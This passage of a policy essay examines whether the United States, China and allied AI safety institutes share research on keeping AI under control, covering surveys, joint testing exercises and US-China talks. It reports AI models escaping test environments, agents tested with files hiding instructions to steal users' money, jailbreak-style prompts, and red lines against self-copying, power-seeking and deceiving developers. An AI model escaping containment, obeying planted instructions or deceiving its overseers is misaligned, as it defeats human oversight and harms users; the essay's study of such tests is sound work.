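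Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. According to Reuters, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, whereas the American debate is about whether it could end humanity. If so, the United States is doing less about AI risk than its debate would suggest, and China is doing more.

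### Europe, Britain and countries that put access first

The European Union has gone furthest in giving the idea legal weight. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way of meeting them. Independent experts drafted the code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. This is limited evidence of what governments believe, because companies build few frontier models in Europe and most of the burden therefore falls on American firms.

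Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and pays for research into keeping AI under control. But its ministers have repeatedly postponed a law on the most powerful models, which their party promised before the 2024 election.

Many other governments worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 mention loss of control, but one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". Kenya's 2025 national strategy is based on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. These priorities are reasonable for a country with no frontier model of its own, although it could still suffer if someone else lost control of theirs.

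China pays attention to these governments. Its latest cooperation plan covers data, access to computing power and open-source development, and aims to narrow the gap between countries, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). These governments have few safety methods to exchange, but they make up most of the UN's membership, and China wants the UN to take the lead on AI. A process that needs their support will probably spend more time on access than on loss of control.

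### What researchers and the public think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers. The polling companies Ipsos and Gallup have surveyed the public, as have the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, and the Future of Life Institute. The Ipsos and Melbourne surveys included people in China.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
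|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 researchers with papers at leading venues; some of them got this question | Probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Ipsos | April–May 2024 | 23,685 adults in 32 countries | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | Yes: China 83%, United States 39% |
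| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024–January 2025 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | Should international laws regulate AI? | Yes: 76% |
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | Yes: 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When should anyone develop superintelligence? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never: 64% |

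The researchers' answers depended on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, without mentioning control, the median fell to 5 percent. The broader question includes the narrower one, so careful reasoning should not have produced a lower estimate. Across the versions, as Roussel and colleagues note, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part. The survey is good evidence that many researchers worry about AI, but it is not a reliable measure of the risk.

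Many experts are also unfamiliar with the argument that Hinton starts from. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will try to keep running and gain resources. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Reading more might make them more worried, but it may also be that worried people are more likely to read about the subject.

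The Chinese respondents to the Ipsos survey were much more positive about AI products than the Americans were, but people can like a chatbot and still fear an AI takeover. Ipsos also surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Still, the contrast suggests that public fear does not drive either government's position, since China's government has written more about losing control of AI even though its public is more relaxed.

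Of the public surveys in the table, only Gallup's specified a downside, slower development, which Americans accepted by a wide margin. The question did not mention China, and adding "even if China gets ahead" might have changed the result. The 64 percent figure comes from a campaigning organisation, though Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it. None of these surveys covered whether respondents' own country should give a rival a safety method.

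In July 2026, AI company employees addressed governments in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". As its title indicates, the letter is about how fast companies develop the most capable systems, so the employees were asking for something closer to restraint than to shared research. Employees know these systems well, and many own shares that would lose value if development slowed. Their letter is therefore better evidence than a poll that the danger deserves attention, but it doesn't show that any government agrees.

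The Chinese government has noticed such warnings. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to remarks by people in the American AI industry, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Guo stated Hinton's premise in almost the same words, calling for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

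### Suspicions about motive

Americans who distrust such statements suspect that China wants chips and technology in exchange for its cooperation. Chinese texts give some grounds for this suspicion. The 2025 action plan calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, argues that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less able and less willing to work together on AI safety. That may well be true, but a government that mainly wanted the controls lifted would also want people to believe it.

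Prestige is another possible motive. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that Beijing probably backed the country's AI safety association mainly to gain a place in international talks.

Chinese officials can be just as suspicious of Americans. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could escape control, and in January 2025 he also argued for tighter controls on selling chips to China. He may sincerely hold both views, but to officials in Beijing the warning can look like a reason for China to stay behind. Elon Musk registered his own AI company in March 2023 and later that month signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

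The evidence does not support the charge that China's talk of losing control of AI is meant only for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 framework was mostly domestic policy rather than diplomacy. TC260 did publish an English translation, but it released the framework at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting that would have given it a far larger foreign audience. The framework also gives Chinese developers detailed instructions, which it would not need if it were meant only to impress Americans.

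A government can also use a real fear as a bargaining tool. In the smallpox campaign, both superpowers wanted prestige and influence, and their vaccine worked anyway. A government's motive matters to Hinton's network mainly if it makes cooperation conditional. If China would share safety methods only in return for chips, the United States would have to weigh the value of those methods against the computing power it would hand over.

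### Real but remote

Chinese leaders have probably heard the case for worrying about AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI reports that three months later, in Shanghai, he warned that an AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what people can predict or control. He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a country a temporary advantage but would weaken human oversight. Yet Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, both in what it says and in what it does.

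A leader can believe the danger is real and still put off acting on it. Hinton's lower figure for the chance of human extinction from AI is 10 percent within thirty years, or about 1.3 percent per four-year term if spread evenly. A president who believed this might pay for some research but would be unlikely to risk losing the race over it. Christiano estimates a 15 percent chance of takeover in three years, a period that would fall largely within one term. So governments that agree with Hinton about the nature of the danger may act quite differently because they disagree about when it will come.

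Doubt about when the danger will arrive weakens the case for restraint more than the case for sharing. The case for pausing depends on expecting great harm from losing control of AI, and a danger that seems distant also seems less serious. Sharing a safety method that does little to improve a rival's AI capabilities carries so little risk that even a mildly worried government could justify it.

The incidents of 2026 made the danger more immediate, but not always in a way that favours cooperation. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Around two weeks later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described the danger as a problem with America rather than with AI in general, writing that advanced American models could endanger China's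 critical infrastructure. Chinese models can escape too. Researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

### What belief would look like

A government shows that it believes in the danger when it does something that would make no sense if it didn't. It might hold back its best model after a failed control test while a rival was releasing one, report an accident before anyone else had discovered it, or hand over a safety method that its own companies could have sold. Continuing the exchange during a dispute over chips or Taiwan would show that the government wanted the research itself, and was not using the talks as a reward to grant or withdraw. Signing a declaration does not show belief in the danger, and neither does adopting rules that mainly burden another country's companies.

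China's mandatory standard for agents will be an early test. If it covers only products that companies sell, ordinary consumer protection would explain it. If it also covers the agents developers use inside their own laboratories, where there are no customers to protect, it would be hard to explain without a fear of losing control. For the United States, the comparable test is whether the government classifies the results of the control research in the 2025 plan or publishes them where Chinese engineers can read them.

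## What the network of AI safety institutes has shared

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union have worked together on testing AI since 2024. The arrangement broadly resembles Hinton's proposal, because each institute works in its own country and they compare what they learn. So far they have mostly compared ways of measuring AI systems rather than ways of keeping them under human control. China is not a member, and most member countries are allies of the United States.

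### How the network formed

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The British government said the institutes would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and would monitor incidents. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Seoul statement.

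The institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. At the meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images and voices. Hinton doubts that rival states would cooperate on research into such fakes, but the network's members were friendly and had little reason to use them against one another.

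### Dropping the word "safety"

In February 2025 Britain turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the American change as a pivot away from "safety". The two governments had different reasons. British ministers stressed security and also wanted their institute to leave questions of bias and free speech alone. The American commerce secretary complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

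When its members met in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its mandate changed too, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the coordinator. The American centre hosted the meeting, so the United States had not left, and dropping the word "safety", which it disliked, probably made it easier to stay. But NIST (2026), the agency that houses the centre, says the centre will continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

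The institutes' new names are a poor guide to their work. Five months after UK AISI dropped "safety" from its title, it launched a large fund for research on controlling AI, and the American agency's renamed industry consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security. The network's new name, however, was if anything more accurate than the old one, because its joint work had been about measurement from the start.

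UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the same ten members met again in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society organisations. The members had just completed their first common guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside testers on choosing tests, recording results and setting up a test so that others can compare its scores with their own. It also covers ways to get the best performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues counted such techniques among the riskier things to share with a rival, but the members evidently thought general advice was harmless enough to publish. They plan to write guidance on testing AI agents next.

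### Two tests of chatbots

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Date | Led by | Models | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | Academic knowledge, invented details, use of languages | Several |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Two open-weight models | Refusing harmful requests | Ten |
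| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Four as agents, two as judges | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking | Nine, for fraud and leaks |

The November 2024 pilot exercise tested whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results when testing the same model. One part checked whether the model added details that weren't in the text it was given. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats a lesson from the early exercises, that small changes in method can make a large difference to the outcome. For example, two institutes that word an instruction differently may disagree about whether a model is safe. A government therefore can't rely on a foreign institute's score until the two have agreed on how to run the test.

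For the February 2025 exercise, participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its judgements. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the judging model's reliability varied too. Literal translations could also miss how people in another country would make the same request.

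Joint tests produce results that a single country would struggle to produce alone. An American company may not notice that its safeguards fail in Telugu, and checking them requires Telugu speakers but no secret information. The United States, however, had already dropped out of the joint tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists nine participants, and the American institute is not among them.

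### The test of AI agents

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because an agent can do something dangerous at any step before it gives a harmless-looking answer. The same nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise, again without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tests of fraud and leaks worked. Each agent received a task and a set of imitation tools, which behaved like programs for reading files or sending money but had no effect on the world. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. Other innocent tasks contained a trap,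 so an agent asked to post a list of tweets might have to notice that one of them contained a password.

The testers took 148 tasks from seven public collections, and Kenya wrote ten more about frauds such as phishing and impersonation. Translating the tasks into eight other languages brought the total to roughly 1,500. The participants also had to translate the tools and decide which parts of the code a programmer in Japan or Kenya would leave in English.

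The agents passed about 40 percent of the tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for the larger model and 35 percent for the smaller one. The best result in the earlier exercise with chatbots was about 99 percent.

The 40 percent pass rate measures more than whether the agents avoided harm. Under the scoring rules, an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. Dangerous behaviour, excessive caution and incompetence would call for quite different remedies. The comparison with chatbots is also rough, because the two exercises used different models and topics. UK AISI says only that the results may point to greater safety problems with agents.

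Two AI models acted as judges, reading the record of each agent's steps and deciding whether it had passed. They disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 percent of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. The true disagreement may have been greater, because the reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts while making their own. One of the judges officially supported only English. UK AISI concludes that such models cannot yet reliably replace human judges. This makes it harder for institutes to test thousands of agent runs, because people read slowly.

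For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two open models on Cybench and InterCode, two collections of hacking puzzles. The models had ten attempts at each puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. When the institutes made the output more random, one model's accuracy fell but the other's hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the puzzles they failed. Those puzzles were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were, and an institute that overlooked them could wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

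None of this work tested whether an AI system would resist shutdown or try to gain power, but some of its lessons would apply to such tests. UK AISI recommends making tasks more realistic, partly so that a model is less likely to detect that it is in a simulation. It also recommends reading an agent's reasoning even when the outcome is harmless.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint test that the network had published since July 2025. In the year that followed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the systems that most need testing are now well ahead of those the institutes tested together.

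### What members exchanged and what they kept

In these exercises, the members shared prompts, translations, imitation tools, scoring instructions, transcripts and results, but not the weights of any secret model. Several of the models were open-weight, and a tester can question a closed model without its weights. The report on agents does not name the models. The institutes also did not publish any classified findings. In a post for the network, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods, but would withhold details of how to get past safeguards and test material on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

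Members played different roles in the three exercises. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya moved from checking answers to writing tasks, and Kenyan researchers helped write the report on agents, but no document shows them running a model. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing to a test and having the computers, access and funding to repeat it independently. Hinton's plan needs institutes with those resources, so that they can try a rival's method for themselves.

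The most sensitive cooperation took place outside the network's exercises. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including the models' ability to help with hacking and biological research. The companies had to let a foreign government's staff examine products that competitors had not yet seen.

That access proved fragile even between close allies. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Anthropic then kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from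 the British testers. By 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, the administration had changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Hinton's institutes would not depend on foreign models, but most members of the existing network do because they have no frontier model of their own. Even UK AISI, the best-funded institute of its kind, would have much less to study without American models.

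Other governments have since promised to share more. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on 13 October. They will share information on frontier models' risks and capabilities and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The declaration gives the institutes' network a role in making results comparable and lists loss of control among the risks to assess, but it sets no date or budget for the repository. Only four of the network's ten members signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

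### Joint reports and research money

Governments have found it easier to share an account of AI's dangers than methods for preventing them. The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, reviews published research. An international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio writes it, with British funding. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the European Union, supported the second edition. The United States had backed the first but declined to back the second, according to Time magazine.

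The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025, limiting it to non-military uses of AI, and approved its 40 members the following February over American opposition. The members serve as individuals and include American and Chinese scientists. Finlay (2026) reports in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wants to link the panel with the institutes' network. Some of the institutes could run tests for the panel, which has no laboratory, and the panel could lend its worldwide legitimacy to these institutes, which speak for few countries.

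UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, comes closer to what Hinton wants. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from several backers, including Canada's institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026, OpenAI had joined, the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the first grants had gone to about 60 projects in eight countries.

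The Alignment Project funds independent researchers rather than government institutes, and they can work without access to a secret frontier model. This makes their work easy to publish, but nobody may know whether a method works on the most capable systems until a company tries it. China can use the published research without paying for it. Britain and Canada apparently accept this free-riding, and it has not stopped them from funding some research, though £27 million is a small sum for a danger this serious.

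### China's separate institutions

China had no counterpart institute to send to San Francisco in November 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched three months later, during a summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that, unlike the American and British institutes, it did not seem set up to test frontier models itself. Its address is at Tsinghua University, and its leading figures include Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

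Several of the association's member institutions test AI models. Their tests range from whether a model can help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether it says things that China considers harmful to its national image. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They also note that one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, provides testing services to the military industry. A separate body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, calls itself "Beijing-AISI", so a network that wanted to admit China would first have to determine which institution to invite.

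China has also founded its own international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, with the UN Secretary-General present. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, none of which belongs to the institutes' network.

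The agreement commits the new organisation to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are broad enough to include safety research, but Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no joint tests, laboratories or exchange of methods. For now, the organisation is stronger evidence that China wants a leading role in AI diplomacy than that it wants to share research on controlling AI.

### Whether to admit China

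China would learn little by joining the network, which already publishes its guide and test reports. The other members might learn more, because they cannot now see how Chinese developers test systems before release. They can already test China's open-weight models without its help, as UK AISI did when Kimi K3 got out of a test environment. Common methods would also help American and Chinese officials understand each other's warnings about a dangerous model, which matters more now that the two governments have begun a dialogue on AI. Membership might also give the Chinese experts who worry most about loss of control more influence at home, which Singer and colleagues argue comes with international standing.

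One argument against admitting China is that it would make the network less useful. Members can discuss a weakness in a test privately before deciding whether to publish it, and with China present they would probably move such conversations to smaller groups of allies. The United States might also leave if China joined. It remains a member but has taken part in only one of the three joint tests, and the American centre already treats the testing of Chinese models partly as a contest. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that presented models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI.

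If China joined, the member institutions of its association would have to contribute tests and results. If the association came only to represent the country, the other members would be sharing their work with diplomats. The network would also need to keep political censorship out of its definition of safety.

A limited invitation would answer most of these objections. The network could ask Chinese laboratories to join one exercise, using public tests and an open-weight model, without admitting them to its private meetings. Singapore would be a natural host, since researchers from Chinese companies and public institutions have already attended its meetings on safety research. Reproducible results from the Chinese laboratories would strengthen the case for membership, and existing members would lose very little if the laboratories did not report any.

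### Allies as evidence about rivals

No two members of the network are military rivals, so its record cannot show whether rivals would share safety research. But allies should find sharing easier than rivals do, because they trust each other more and lose less if the other gets ahead. If even allies don't share methods for keeping AI under control, that counts against Hinton's expectation that rivals would do so happily.

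How much the lack of shared training methods matters depends on the reason for it. The American request to withhold models from Britain shows some reluctance to share, but it concerned access to models, which Hinton's plan would not require. The published record of the joint tests contains no sign that any institute refused another's request for a training method. A simpler explanation is that the institutes had no such methods to share, because they were set up to test models, while companies do much of the work on controlling them.

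Fear of an AI takeover has not been the network's main motive either. UK AISI justifies its work mostly on the grounds that tests need to be comparable and that the public needs to trust AI enough to adopt it. Those are good reasons for friendly trading partners to cooperate, but they give a government no particular reason to help a rival.

Hinton is now asking for more than an exchange of research. In October 2026, he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The institutes' network does neither. Setting binding standards would require authority over companies that are mostly American, and the United States rejects that kind of international control.

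## What the United States and China have done together

The United States and China lead the AI race and prepare for war against each other. If they shared safety research, that would be strong evidence for Hinton's argument. Their scientists have published together for years. Their governments have mostly just talked. Since September 2026, the governments have also been setting up a way to warn each other of accidents.

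### Papers written together

Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017. This is weaker evidence about AI safety in particular than it seems, because China has long been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American science as a whole and would probably lead in most technical subjects.

The number of joint papers is also limited. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. About 40 percent had an author at an American institution and 12 percent had one at a Chinese institution, so at most 12 percent had both.

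Counts like these use a broad definition of safety. A paper on why a car's camera misreads a dirty stop sign may qualify, though it has nothing to do with AI escaping human control. The counts also go by where authors work, not where they come from, so a Chinese doctoral student in California counts as American. They cover only published work. Two professors can write a paper about a small open-weight model without either government giving up anything, so the figures show that researchers in the two countries are willing to work together but don't show that the states would share what they keep secret.

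Both governments have made such work harder. Under the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. Several of those cases collapsed, but many scientists of Chinese origin became wary of joint projects. China has tightened its controls on sending data abroad. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the United States includes AI. The main legal framework for joint government research therefore does not cover the AI safety work that Hinton wants them to do.

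### What the scientists asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on advice for governments. The first was in England in October 2023. The next three produced the statements that are best known:

| Meeting | Some of the signatories | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
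| Venice, September 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Yao, former Irish president Mary Robinson | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, a fund for safety and verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao | Safety checks before release, red lines that states can verify, research on AI that is safe by design |

In Beijing, the scientists listed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about whether it could do any of these things. Four of the five would apply even if nobody had set out to misuse the system.

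Of the three statements, the Venice statement comes closest to Hinton's network. Its signatories called AI safety a global public good and wanted governments, companies and charities to pay for research independent of the developers, including work on verification methods. Most of the other requests concern restraint or regulation, and a government could accept every red line without sharing any training methods with a rival.

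No government has adopted the red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, were still asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had already promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own limits, which is a much weaker commitment than a common list.

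The scientists may have had more influence in China. Yao and Fu Ying, who has also taken part in the dialogues, are leading figures in the country's AI safety association. The scenario in China's 2025 safety framework, in which AI copies itself and seeks power, also resembles two of the red lines. This doesn't prove the scientists influenced the framework, since its drafters could have read the same ideas in many other papers.

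The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also held private talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Such meetings let people learn how the other side thinks, but the participants can't commit their governments, and company staff have strong reasons not to discuss how their best models work.

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, and officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. They exchanged views on the risks but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their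 technology. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

Cooperation was easier at the UN, where that year each country co-sponsored the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution dealt with safe and trustworthy AI for development, and the Chinese one with helping poorer countries build their AI skills.

The most specific result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own accounts of the meeting, so each can be held to its own public statement. They did not set up any way to verify compliance. The promise also required little of either side, since a president has little wish to hand that decision to a machine.

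Such contacts can easily stop over unrelated disputes. Four months earlier, in July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they set up boards to handle trade and investment. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the Beijing and Washington meetings, but the definite commitments date from September.

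On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

The White House then published a fact sheet with two commitments, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for SI incidents. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

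China confirmed the agreement but did not fully adopt the American terminology. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, whereas a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The wording matters because most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that does not yet exist. An official who read the agreement that way could conclude that no incident so far had to be reported.

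Trump's own account of the talks was negative. Al Bayan quotes him telling reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

The agreement came out of trade diplomacy. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic consultations just before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. Both have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva did not. But they also negotiate over tariffs and rare metals, so a breakdown in the trade talks could easily end the AI dialogue too.

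### What happened in November

Shortly before the next summit, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, though it had no obvious reason to invent this. Bessent also said that the two countries were establishing the incident channel, which suggests that it was still unfinished nearly seven weeks after the agreement.

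Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua does not mention any session of the AI dialogue, exchange of testing practices or progress on the channel. A day later, the United States had still not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

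There is no public record of AI officials meeting separately for the promised November round. But The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, where they did talk about AI. If that meeting counts as the round, the round produced a spoken understanding about weapons.

On television on 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding was not in any written statement. Bessent's wording shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first wording would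 require a person to take part when a drone chooses a target, while the second would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the campaign.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear rules about which decisions stay with people. A person who has ten seconds to approve each target has little control over the decision.

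The presidents' next chance will be the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* reports that new technologies are on the agenda. But Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had cut much else from the programme and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

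### What an incident channel needs

Setting up a telephone line between two capitals is easier than agreeing on how to use it. In September, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and companies usually learn of them first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would therefore need domestic rules requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, though those rules were not written for AI agents. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to report critical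 AI safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is much too slow for warning another country, and the reports go to a state government, which is not responsible for American foreign policy.

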